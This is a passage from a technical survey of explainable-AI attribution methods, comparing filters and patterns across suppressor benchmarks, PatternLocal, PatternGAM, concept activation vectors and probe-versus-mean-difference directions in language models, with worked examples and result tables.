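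The pattern methods have a different weakness on the rigid task. Suppose a bright spot appears at x₁ in a quarter of the images, at x₂ in another quarter, and nowhere in the rest. A neuron with the filter (1, 1) detects it in either place. Its pattern is (½, ½), because each input accounts for half of the variation in the neuron's output. When the spot is at x₁, the input is (1, 0), but both pattern methods return (½, ½), assigning half of the credit to x₂, where there is no spot. Multiplying the input by the weights gives the correct answer, (1, 0). With more possible positions, the pattern methods assign a smaller share of the credit to the correct one.

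This explains much of the difference between the tasks. A pattern averages over the dataset, which helps when the informative pixels stay in place and hurts when they move. A convolutional network reduces this problem because each neuron responds to one small area, but it still has several layers, so the problems of chaining patterns remain.

Clark and colleagues conclude that suppressors make explanations worse, because most scores were lower on blurred noise than on white noise. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of suppressors, because the signal weight also fell, from 0.64 on white noise to 0.04 on blurred noise in the multiplicative task and from 0.575 to 0.375 in the rigid task. Only XOR used the same weight, 0.1, for both backgrounds.

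### Why an edge detector can win

The Laplace filter subtracts the brightness of neighboring pixels from that of the pixel between them. If brightness changes slowly across the image, the neighbors cancel it almost completely, much as the toy filter (1, −1) cancels a shared distractor. Clark and colleagues blurred the noise with a width of 10 pixels and the edges of the shapes with a width of only 1.5. Because the filter's response falls roughly with the square of the blur width, it suppresses the noise far more than the shapes.

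The filter therefore finds the shapes without using the network. A high score on such images shows that a heat map marks the right place, but not that it describes the model. Clark and colleagues advise particular caution about the rigid task, where the networks needed such a strong signal that the shapes stood out.

Gjølbye and colleagues say edge detectors succeed because the tetrominoes have sharp lines. They also used brain scans with artificial lesions, which have irregular shapes and no clear edges, and show examples where both edge filters miss the lesions. They did not test PatternNet or PatternAttribution, so the results on these scans do not show whether the older pattern methods would do better on less artificial images.

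*Feature salience* examined the same problem with photographs of cats and dogs. The researchers added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, to half of each in a second, and to none in a third. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark to tell cats from dogs, since their AUROC was 0.92 on images watermarked in the same proportions but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

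The heat maps hardly reflected this difference. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the area's relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or noise during training explained at most 3%.

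*Feature salience* concludes that conspicuous structures matter much more than what the network has learned. This is convincing for the comparison between clue and noise, but training also had an effect. The watermark received higher importance scores in networks that had never seen one than in the others, and this difference explained up to 33% of the variance in one comparison. Networks that had never seen a watermark had no chance to learn to ignore it, so part of the high score may be accurate.

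### Does the answer key describe the network?

All these benchmarks derive the key from the data, but a network may solve the task without using every input the key marks as informative. In the linear task of XAI-TRIS, a network could use only the upper left corner, predicting the first class if it contains a T and the second otherwise. A correct explanation of this network would leave the lower right corner blank. Importance mass accuracy would not penalize this omission, but precision would, and so would the earth mover's distance, though less.

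High accuracy is some evidence of which inputs a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same distribution of backgrounds for every class. Its networks reach about 99% accuracy, so the paper assumes that they use the shapes. They must get the class from the shapes, because the background contains no information about it. But accuracy does not show which parts of a shape a network uses, or whether it also uses the background to cancel noise. The 80% accuracy threshold in XAI-TRIS leaves even more uncertainty about which inputs a network uses.

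The size of the networks is another limitation. Clark and colleagues tested one dense and one convolutional architecture, both far smaller than VGG-16. In deeper networks, class information can disappear at more points along the chain of patterns, so good scores on small networks may not carry over.

For text, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses an unsolvable task, which removes the need to label informative words. In one of its three artificial datasets, each input consists of 20 items drawn from the word "table", the word "the" and a period, and neither their type nor their position should help to predict the label. A method that consistently favors one position or one type of item is counted as biased. This test can reveal unjustified credit, but not whether a method finds informative words. The network might also respond more strongly to some positions, in which case a heat map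 that marks them would be correct.

An answer key derived from the data may not match what an imperfect trained network computes. *XAI-Units* (2025) addresses this uncertainty by pairing synthetic data with handcrafted models. Because researchers set the weights themselves, they know exactly what the model computes, but they still have to decide whether the answer key should include suppressors.

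## Patterns estimated around a single input

PatternNet and PatternAttribution average each neuron's pattern over the whole dataset and chain the patterns across layers. *PatternLocal*, by Gjølbye and colleagues, instead computes a new pattern for each input it explains, using training examples similar to that input. It approximates the network as a whole, so it doesn't chain patterns across layers.

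### Two regressions

The first step approximates the model near the chosen input x* with a linear model, called a *surrogate*. One way to fit the surrogate is LIME, which for images usually works with *superpixels*, patches of neighboring pixels. LIME replaces random selections of superpixels with a reference value, runs the model on these altered copies, and fits a linear regression to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that keep more of the original. KernelSHAP uses the same regression but weights the copies differently, so that the surrogate's coefficients approximate Shapley values. The gradient at x* can also serve as the coefficients.

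In each case the result is a filter w, which may give credit to suppressors. The second step converts it into a pattern with the help of real training examples. Let z be the simplified version of a training example, with one number per superpixel for instance, and let ỹ = w·z be the surrogate's output for it. PatternLocal looks for the vector u that best reconstructs z from ỹ:

a = argmin_u E[K(z) ‖z − uỹ‖²] + λQ(u).

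The average E runs over the training data. The kernel K gives more weight to examples close to x*, and Q penalizes large entries of u, with a strength set by λ. For the ridge penalty, Q(u) = ‖u‖², setting the derivative to zero gives

(E_K[ỹ²] + λ)u = E_K[zỹ],

where E_K is the kernel-weighted average. If z and ỹ both average zero under the kernel's weights, the solution is

a = cov_K[z, ỹ] / (var_K[ỹ] + λ).

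This is the formula from neuroimaging, computed on nearby data and with a ridge penalty λ added to the denominator. Gjølbye and colleagues include the penalty to keep the regression stable when few examples are nearby. It shrinks every entry by the same factor, so it cannot change the pattern's direction or the ranking of the inputs. A penalty on absolute values can change both because it sets small entries to zero.

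The regression uses the surrogate's output because a pattern computed from the true labels would explain the task, not the model. A tumor, for example, would covary with the diagnosis even if the network ignored it. However, the surrogate's errors carry over to the explanation. LIME fits the surrogate to altered copies of one image, and PatternLocal then applies the surrogate to other images, where it may approximate the network poorly.

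### XOR with a suppressor

Gjølbye and colleagues demonstrate the method on the inputs

x = (s₁ + d, s₂ − d, d),

where s₁, s₂ and d are independent, normally distributed and average zero. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so neither s₁ nor s₂ predicts it alone. The third input is a suppressor, which a classifier needs in order to recover s₁ = x₁ − x₃ and s₂ = x₂ + x₃. The ideal classifier takes the sign of f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient is

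w = (x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

The paper uses a smooth version of the sign function, which multiplies all three weights by the same factor. The suppressor's weight is zero only where s₁ = s₂, so the gradient nearly always credits it. However, the weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0, and this makes d cancel from the surrogate's output:

w·x = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + (w₁ − w₂ + w₃)d = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂.

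If d has variance D, the covariances of x₃ with the three inputs are D, −D and D. The covariance of x₃ with the output is therefore D(w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = 0. If s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, x₁ and x₂ have covariances w₁ and w₂ with the output, so the pattern is proportional to (w₁, w₂, 0). At a point with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the filter is (1, 2, 1) and the pattern's direction is (1, 2, 0).

### How the width of the kernel changes the result

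Gjølbye and colleagues state this result for any isotropic kernel, meaning one that depends only on the distance from x*. But the calculation above uses covariances from the full dataset, and restricting the data to a neighborhood changes them.

For normally distributed data with covariance C and the kernel exp(−‖x − x*‖²/2h²), the kernel-weighted covariance is

(C⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The choice of x* moves the average of the weighted data but not their covariance. If the width h is large, the result is close to C and the suppressor's score is close to zero. If h is very small, the result is approximately h²I, because the examples in a tiny ball spread equally in all directions. Multiplying the filter by h²I changes only its length, so a very narrow kernel returns the filter.

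Suppose all three variances are 1, h = 1 and w = (1, 2, 1). The matrix C⁻¹ + I then has the rows (2, 0, −1), (0, 2, 1) and (−1, 1, 4). Multiplying its inverse by w gives

(7/12, 11/12, 1/6).

The suppressor's share of the total falls from 25% in the filter to 10%. In the table, each pattern is scaled so that its entries add up to 1.

| Kernel width h | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
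| Very wide | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Very narrow | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The suppressor gets credit because selecting similar examples creates a correlation. Examples near x* have similar values of s₁ + d, so those with a larger d tend to have a smaller s₁. They also have similar values of s₂ − d, so those with a larger d tend to have a larger s₂. Within the neighborhood, d is therefore associated with the surrogate's output, s₁ + 2s₂, even though d is independent of both signals in the full dataset.

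The appendix to the preprint does not resolve the difficulty. It introduces an isotropic kernel but fills the kernel-weighted covariance matrix with the variances of the full dataset, without assuming that the kernel is wide. In a simulation with 2,500 points, PatternLocal's average score for the suppressor was almost zero, while the scores from LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient were substantial. Only a wide kernel would produce this result.

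The kernel would work better if it measured distance relative to the spread of the data, using (x − x*)·C⁻¹(x − x*) in place of ‖x − x*‖². The local covariance would then be C h²/(1 + h²), a multiple of C, so the suppressor's score would be zero at every width. This result is exact only for normally distributed data.

The appendix does assume that the data are centered, which requires subtracting the averages separately for each explained input, using the kernel's weights. For the same point with d = 1, so that x* = (3, 0, 1), subtracting only the dataset's overall average with h = 1 gives a solution proportional to (613, 17, 254). The suppressor's share would then be 29%, which is more than the filter gives it.

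### Finding enough nearby data

A wide kernel solves the suppressor problem in the example, but it makes the covariance less local. With many inputs, there may be no kernel width that keeps the covariance local and still uses enough examples to estimate it. Suppose the training set has 36,000 images with 4,096 independent pixels of variance 1, the same sizes as in XAI-TRIS. For a typical image, a kernel with h = 5 puts so much weight on the closest examples that the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is about 5 images. With h = 10 it is about 20,000 images, but the local covariance is then 99% of the global one.

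Narrower kernels are practical when pixels are correlated, because the images then vary in fewer independent directions, and when superpixels reduce the number of inputs. In both cases, the kernel can again be narrow enough for suppressors to receive attribution.

Gjølbye and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs representative data near each input, which is a problem especially when data are private or scarce. The examples must also be aligned, so that a given pixel or superpixel shows roughly the same thing in each. The researchers expect this to hold for standardized medical scans but not for ordinary photographs.

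### Results on XAI-TRIS

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the linear, XOR and rigid tasks of XAI-TRIS, with 64 × 64 images and either white or blurred noise. They used dense and convolutional networks with test accuracy above 90%. They compared PatternLocal with LIME, five methods based on gradients or altered backward rules, and two edge-detection filters, but not with PatternNet or PatternAttribution.

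The main results, for the dense network with individual pixels as inputs, are plotted as curves without numerical values. PatternLocal clearly outperformed all the other methods on XOR with both types of noise and on the rigid task with white noise. On the rigid task with blurred noise, it did much better than the other explanation methods but no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse.

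An additional experiment isolates the effect of suppressors better than the original benchmark did. The signal weight in the XOR task stayed at 0.2 while blurred noise gradually replaced white noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal's scores remained stable, so its lead over LIME grew. This is the best evidence that the correction works as intended on a nonlinear problem.

Removing suppressors cannot be the only benefit, though. In the example images, PatternLocal's advantage was most obvious with white noise, which contains no suppressors. The covariance suggests why. Let T and L be the images of the two shapes in the XOR task, scaled by the signal weight, and let N be the variance of the white noise. Over the full dataset,

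cov[x]w = Nw + T(T·w) + L(L·w).

The last two terms add complete pictures of both shapes to the heat map, even if the filter uses only a few pixels of each. This is correct for a pattern, because every pixel of a shape varies with the shape's sign, and it scores well against the answer key. But someone looking at the map could not tell which of those pixels the network depends on.

The tuning procedure is a more practical concern. For each combination of task and noise level, the researchers tried 200 configurations and kept the one whose heat maps were closest to the ground truth on validation images. They then measured performance on separate test images. PatternLocal had four hyperparameters to tune, LIME had one, and three of the competing methods had none. One of PatternLocal's four, λ, had no effect in the main comparison because the researchers rescaled the maps afterward.

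The kernel width is the most worrying setting because tuning it against an answer key that excludes suppressors can select a width at which they receive little credit. In practice nobody has such a key, and the XOR example shows that a poorly chosen width can restore much of the suppressor's credit. The results therefore show what PatternLocal can achieve with a well-chosen width, but not how to choose one without the key.

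### Artificial lesions in brain scans

The second benchmark places three to five artificial lesions on each brain scan from a collection of healthy adults. The network has to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. Each image has 128 × 128 pixels, far more than the number of training images (2,500), so Gjølbye and colleagues used superpixels for LIME and PatternLocal.

The first error is the earth mover's distance between the heat map and the lesions, and the second is the share of importance that falls outside the lesions. Lower values are better for both. The last two columns include only areas with importance above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

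| Method | Distance, full map | Share outside, full map | Distance, top areas | Share outside, top areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Saliency map | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
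| DeepLIFT | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |

PatternLocal beat only LIME on full maps. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that the many superpixels with moderate scores add up to a large error. They consider the top areas a more realistic test because people often look only at these. PatternLocal had the lowest distance on the top areas, but five other methods placed a larger share of their importance on the lesions. The scores of those five varied much more between images, with standard deviations from 0.33 to 0.43, compared with 0.06 for PatternLocal.

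The paper's tables support the claim that converting LIME's filter into a pattern improves LIME. This conversion nearly halved the distance for the top areas and reduced the average number of highlighted superpixels from 4.5 to 2.5. The tables do not support the paper's broader conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

The published version, which Gjølbye and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds an experiment with electrical brain recordings of people imagining movements. They describe the resulting explanations as physiologically plausible, but plausibility is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

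### Corrections for additive models

Some nonlinear models have a structure that makes a local surrogate unnecessary. A *generalized additive model* computes a separate function of each input and adds up the results:

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ….

An additive model may also include functions of two inputs. F is the prediction itself or, when the model predicts a probability, usually the log-odds. Analysts can plot each *shape function* fᵢ as a curve, so these models are often considered easy to interpret. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that the curves have the same problem as linear weights, since a suppressor's curve can be steep even though the input is unrelated to the target.

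Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the corresponding pattern formula in slides with the same title:

aᵢ = cov[fᵢ(xᵢ), F] / var[F].

In a linear model each fᵢ is wᵢxᵢ, so the formula reduces to the product of filter and pattern that PatternAttribution uses.

Applying the same formula to pairs of inputs also solves the XOR example without a kernel. Expanding the ideal function gives

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ − x₃² = s₁s₂.

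The term x₁x₂ equals s₁s₂ − s₁d + s₂d − d². Only s₁s₂ covaries with the output, since the other three parts have zero covariance with s₁s₂. The pair (x₁, x₂) receives all the credit, and every term with the suppressor receives none. This works because the function is a sum of terms with at most two inputs each, which is generally not true of a deep network.

*PatternGAM* corrects the curves themselves by fitting a logistic regression for each input, with that input's shape function fᵢ as the only predictor. It then plots bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ, where bᵢ and dᵢ are the fitted slope and constant. If the shape function predicts nothing by itself, bᵢ is zero and the corrected curve is flat.

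Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to a model that predicts death from the hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. They distinguish three kinds of discrepancy between the original and corrected curves:

- A *classical suppressor* carries no information about mortality, although the model uses it.
- A *negative suppressor* is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction.
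- An *indirect cause* predicts mortality by itself but is not used once the other inputs are available.

The second case occurs in the toy model when x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e + 0.2y, which gives y = 1.25x₁ − 1.25x₂. The second input tends to rise with y, but its curve in the model has a negative slope bᵢ. Because bᵢ is negative, the correction flips the curve so that it slopes upward.

PatternGAM multiplies each curve by a single factor, so it can rescale or flip the curve but cannot remove the suppressing part and keep the rest. Suppose the target is u + e² and the inputs are x₁ = u + e and x₂ = e, where u and e are independent standard normal variables. The ideal model has f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂² − x₂, where x₂² predicts the target and −x₂ cancels the noise in x₁. Since the target is numerical, ordinary regression replaces logistic regression, and b₂ is ⅔. The corrected curve still has its lowest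 point at x₂ = ½, but the average target for each value of x₂ is lowest at x₂ = 0.

The original shape functions may not be unique either. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several ways in which different sets of functions can give the same predictions, and they urge restraint in calling such models interpretable. For example, an analyst can move a term that depends only on x₁ into the function for the pair (x₁, x₂) without changing the predictions, but the pattern formula then attributes that term to the pair instead of x₁.

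Clark and colleagues report significant improvements on XAI-TRIS over common attribution methods and the usual reading of additive models. They introduce PatternQLR, a version for polynomial models, and a form of the earth mover's distance that does not penalize a heat map for omitting informative pixels. Their second study of real data uses COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending.

The group's 2026 work moves toward causal explanations with cc-Shapley. In an example from Clark and colleagues, ordinary Shapley values make a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, while cc-Shapley reverses the sign. They compare the cc-Shapley result to a fit with one input at a time, which is also the basis of PatternGAM's corrected curves.

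## Attributing behavior to concepts

If a skin-cancer classifier's heat map highlights a corner that contains both a mole and the end of a ruler, the map doesn't show which one mattered. Concept-based methods attribute the output to features that people can name, such as "ruler", "red wing" or, in a language model, "positive sentiment", rather than to pixels.

These methods use a layer's *activations*, the list h of its neurons' outputs for one input. They assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. The direction normally involves many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several concepts. Here too, the filter, which is the direction that best detects a concept, may differ from the pattern, which is the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears.

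### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction that represents a concept. To find one, researchers record the network's activations on examples with and without the concept. They usually train a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine, to separate the two groups, and take its weights as the CAV. These weights are a filter, so the result is called a *filter-CAV*.

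Been Kim, who also worked on PatternNet, and several colleagues introduced CAVs as part of a method called TCAV (testing with CAVs). If g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations at the chosen layer, and v is the CAV, then an example's sensitivity to the concept is the dot product g·v. This is the rate at which the class score changes as the activations move along v. The *TCAV score* is the fraction of examples containing the concept that have positive sensitivity. If moving toward "red wing" raises a bird species' class score in 90 of 100 pictures of red-winged birds, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score near 0 means the concept lowers the class score, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as a sensitivity of 10.

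### The pattern of a concept

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that a classifier's weights are the wrong vector for this purpose, because they also depend on whatever the classifier has to cancel. They reverse the regression. A filter-CAV comes from predicting the concept label c from the activations, and their *pattern-CAV* comes from predicting each activation from the label:

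a = cov[h, c] / var[c].

For a yes/no concept, this is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Let c be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let p be the fraction of examples with the concept, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations with and without it. Then

- E[hc] = p m₁
- E[h]E[c] = (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀) p
- cov[h, c] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)
- var[c] = p(1 − p)

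and dividing the third line by the fourth gives a = m₁ − m₀. If the labels are 1 and −1, the result is half as long but points the same way.

PatternNet's patterns describe how a neuron's input varies with its output. A pattern-CAV instead uses labels supplied by people, because it aims to find where the network represents a concept that people have defined. This doesn't establish whether the network uses the concept, which the gradient is supposed to show.

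### Why the gradient needs a pattern

In g·v, the gradient g gives the sensitivity of the class score to each activation, so it is a kind of filter. The CAV v should describe how the activations change when the concept appears, so that the product gives the resulting change in the class score. If the CAV is a filter instead, the product only compares two sets of weights, and the result depends on the units in which the network stores its activations.

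Suppose a layer has two activations, the gradient is (3, 1), the concept's pattern is (1, 0) and its filter is (1, −1). Multiplying the first activation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (0.3, 1) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Filter | (1, −1) | (0.1, −1) |
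| Gradient · pattern | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient · filter | 2 | −0.97 |

The pattern grows with the activation and the gradient shrinks, so their product stays at 3. The filter also shrinks, because a classifier needs a smaller weight on a larger input. With the filter, a concept that seemed to raise the class score now seems to lower it, even though the network behaves the same. If the gradient is the same for every example, the TCAV score computed with the filter falls from 1 to 0.

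Pahde and colleagues prove that the weights of a logistic regression without a penalty shrink in this way. Scaling every CAV to length 1 does not help the filter. It would change the pattern's sensitivity in the rescaled network to 0.3 but leave the sign, and therefore the TCAV score, unchanged. Standardizing the activations before training the classifier removes the dependence on units if the researcher also converts the gradient to the standardized units. Pahde and colleagues note that this step is commonly skipped when computing CAVs.

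Standardizing does not remove the effect of distractors. In a two-dimensional test by Pahde and colleagues, a linear model has the weights (1, −1) and the concept moves the activations along (1, 1), so adding the concept leaves the output unchanged. The pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero for every distractor direction, but the filter-CAV's sensitivity changed with the direction. For example, if the noise in the two activations is independent, with variance 2 in the first and 1 in the second, the best filter is proportional to (1, 2), and its product with the model's weights is −1. If the variances are swapped, the filter is proportional to (2, 1) and the product is +1. Under TCAV, the concept would appear to always lower the output in the first case and always raise it in the second.

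This test also shows a weakness of the TCAV score. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so even a tiny error in the CAV gives every example a sensitivity of the same sign. Pahde and colleagues treat 0.5 as the correct score for a concept without influence, but their formula would give 0, because it counts only positive sensitivities and the sensitivity to such a concept is exactly zero.

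### Experiments with inserted concepts

To test CAVs on image classifiers, Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they controlled the concept:

- *ISIC2019* contains photographs of skin lesions. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images.
- *Pediatric Bone Age* contains X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorts into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
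- *FunnyBirds* contains computer-generated birds. They made 10 classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose all the other parts at random.

They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset. For every test image, they produced one version with the concept and one without, and took the difference between the two versions' activations as the true concept direction for that image. They averaged the cosine between this direction and the CAV across the test images.

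Pattern-CAVs were significantly closer to the true directions than support vector machine weights in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. Filter-CAVs more accurately separated images with the concept from those without it. Scaling the activations beforehand improved the filter-CAVs' alignment, but pattern-CAVs still aligned better.

The alignment test favors pattern-CAVs by design. If the two groups are the same images with and without the concept, the difference between their means is exactly the average of the individual true directions. The test does show that a trained classifier's weights can be far from this average, even when the classifier detects the concept better than the pattern-CAV does.

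The TCAV test used FunnyBirds, where a network has to rely on the defining part because nothing else predicts the class. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5 for each class, with 0.5 the largest possible distance. Pattern-CAVs reached this maximum with all three networks. Filter-CAVs did not reach it with VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. They did with ResNet18, but their sensitivity was spread over the whole image instead of the defining part. With VGG16, for some images of birds defined by their wings, noise in the filter-CAV outweighed the positive sensitivity at the wings and made the total negative.

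This measure ignores the sign. A method that wrongly reported a negative influence for every image would have a TCAV score of 0, which is also 0.5 away from the middle. A perfect result therefore shows that the sensitivity has a consistent sign, but not that the sign is correct.

### Correcting a network that uses a shortcut

A more practical way to test a CAV is to use it to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues continued training with an added penalty of (g·v)², where v is the CAV of an unwanted concept such as the timestamp. If the penalty works, the class score stops responding to the concept.

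With a filter-CAV, the network can reduce the penalty to zero and still use the shortcut. With the earlier pattern (1, 0) and filter (1, −1), a network with the gradient (1, 1) has no penalty along the filter, since 1 − 1 = 0, but its output still rises by 1 when the concept moves the activations by (1, 0). A penalty along the pattern would bring the first entry of the gradient to zero.

Pahde and colleagues compared the pattern-CAV with filter-CAVs from logistic regression, a support vector machine and two linear regressions with different penalties. The artifact appears in all of the biased test images and none of the clean ones.

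| Network and dataset | Biased images, uncorrected | Biased images, best filter-CAV | Biased images, pattern-CAV | Clean images, uncorrected → pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Bone Age | 50% | 70% | 75% | 78% → 78% |
| VGG16, ISIC2019 | 28% | 37% | 69% | 82% → 80% |
| ResNet18, Bone Age | 48% | 74% | 67% | 76% → 75% |
| ResNet18, ISIC2019 | 54% | 60% | 73% | 84% → 76% |
| EfficientNet-B0, Bone Age | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79% → 74% |
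| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC2019 | 55% | 55% | 61% | 87% → 86% |

The pattern-CAV gave the highest accuracy on biased images in five of the six cases. The largest gain was for VGG16 on the skin images, where the share of an LRP heat map that fell on the timestamp also dropped from 62% to 26%, but only to 54% with the best filter-CAV. This share hardly changed with any CAV in the other two networks. The correction also lowered accuracy on clean images by 8 points for ResNet18 on the skin images and by 5 points for EfficientNet-B0 on the X-rays.

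The benefit was smaller for artifacts that were already in the skin photographs. With VGG16, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid from 75% to 79%, and the best filter-CAV raised it to 78%. For rulers, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy from 72% to 79%, and the best filter-CAV raised it to 77%. For skin markers, no CAV made a difference.

Pahde and colleagues recommend filter-CAVs for applications that only need to detect whether a concept is present. One example is a concept bottleneck model, which first scores an input on a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores.

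### Correlated concepts

The main objection to pattern-CAVs is that a difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups, whether or not it belongs to the concept. A small example shows how serious this can be.

Suppose a layer represents two concepts, c and b, along perpendicular directions of length 1, so that its activations are h = (c, b). Both concepts have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The model's output is b, so the gradient is (0, 1) and c has no effect. The pattern for c is

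cov[h, c] / var[c] = (1, 0.6),

because b rises by 0.6 on average when c rises by 1. Its product with the gradient is 0.6, so the pattern wrongly credits c with more than half the influence of b. The filter for c is (1, 0), since the first activation alone gives c exactly, and its product with the gradient is zero, which is correct.

If c causes b in the world, 0.6 can be the average change in the output when c rises by 1. It is still the wrong measure of whether the model uses c. The same conflict between explaining the model and explaining the data arose for individual inputs.

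The filter succeeds in this example only because there is no noise and the two directions are perpendicular. If each activation has independent noise of variance 1, b helps to estimate c, so the best filter for c becomes (0.45, 0.16) and the sensitivity rises to 0.16. If there is no noise but b moves the activations along (0.6, 0.8), a model that reads only b has the gradient (0, 1.25), and the filter for c must be (1, −0.75) to cancel b. The dot product of the gradient and the filter is then −0.94, although c still has no effect on the model's output.

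| Situation (the correct score is always 0) | Filter | Pattern | Pattern with c and b uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions, no noise | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions, noise of variance 1 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), no noise | −0.94 | 0.6 | 0 |

One possible remedy, based on the last column, is to compute the pattern from *balanced data*, chosen so that b is equally common with and without c. The contribution of b then cancels in the difference of means. The balanced examples can come from outside the network's training data. Even if every waterbird in the training set is photographed over water, a researcher can place waterbirds and landbirds on both water and land backgrounds and compute the direction for "water" from those pictures.

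*Paired data* go further by pairing each input with a version in which only the concept has changed. Everything the two versions share cancels, including features nobody thought to label. But changing only one concept can be difficult. A pasted band-aid also covers part of the skin, and making a sentence more polite usually makes it longer.

If labels for b are available, another option is to regress the activations on both labels at once. In all three situations in the table, this gives (1, 0) for c, apart from sampling error. The regression cannot correct for a concept that has no labels, and it fails if c and b always occur together.

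The problem may also have affected the repair experiments. The timestamps appeared only on melanoma images, so unless both groups come from that class, the difference of means also contains features of melanoma. Penalizing the network for using those features would reduce its accuracy on clean images, as happened with ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues suggest that useful signals correlated with the artifact could explain ResNet18's poorer result on the X-rays, and leave separating correlated concepts to future research.

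### Concept directions in language models

Researchers who study language models use the same two vectors under other names. A *probe* is usually a linear classifier that detects a concept in the activations, so its weights are a filter. The *difference of means* is the pattern. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this correspondence explicit in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They recommend the probe for detecting a concept and the difference of means for limiting a model's reliance on it. Their derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction, which balanced data are meant to ensure.

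They also show that the choice matters when someone wants to erase a concept from the activations. The toy data from the beginning, x = (y + e, e), illustrate their argument:

- Removing the component along the filter (1, −1) leaves (y/2 + e, y/2 + e). Another linear probe can still predict y from this, with a correlation of 0.45 if y and e have variance 1.
- Removing the component along the pattern (1, 0) leaves (0, e), which contains no information about y.
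- Measuring y with the filter and subtracting that amount along the pattern leaves (e, e), the distractor. It is also the root point that PatternAttribution uses for this input.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to reconstruct the activations. Fel and colleagues therefore describe the encoder's weights for a feature as a filter and the decoder's direction for that feature as a pattern.

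A feature's encoder weights and decoder direction are identical only if all the directions in the dictionary are perpendicular. For two features with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder needs the weights (1, −0.75) to measure the first without responding to the second. These are the vectors from the last row of the table, and multiplying the gradient by the encoder's weights leads to the same error. Attributing an output to a feature requires multiplying the gradient by the feature's decoder direction, and then by the encoder's value for how much of the feature is present.

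The filter and the pattern are sometimes close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic-regression weights with differences of means for two concepts in two language models. For compassion, the average cosine between them was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups of activations overlapped more. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, not much less than the 45 degrees in the toy model.

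### Does the best detector give the best control?

Researchers can test a direction in a language model by adding it to the activations while the model processes text, which is called *steering*, and observing how the output changes. If a difference of means describes how the activations change when a concept appears, it should steer the model better than a probe's direction.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared not just the two vectors but a whole series of directions between them:

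(Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀).

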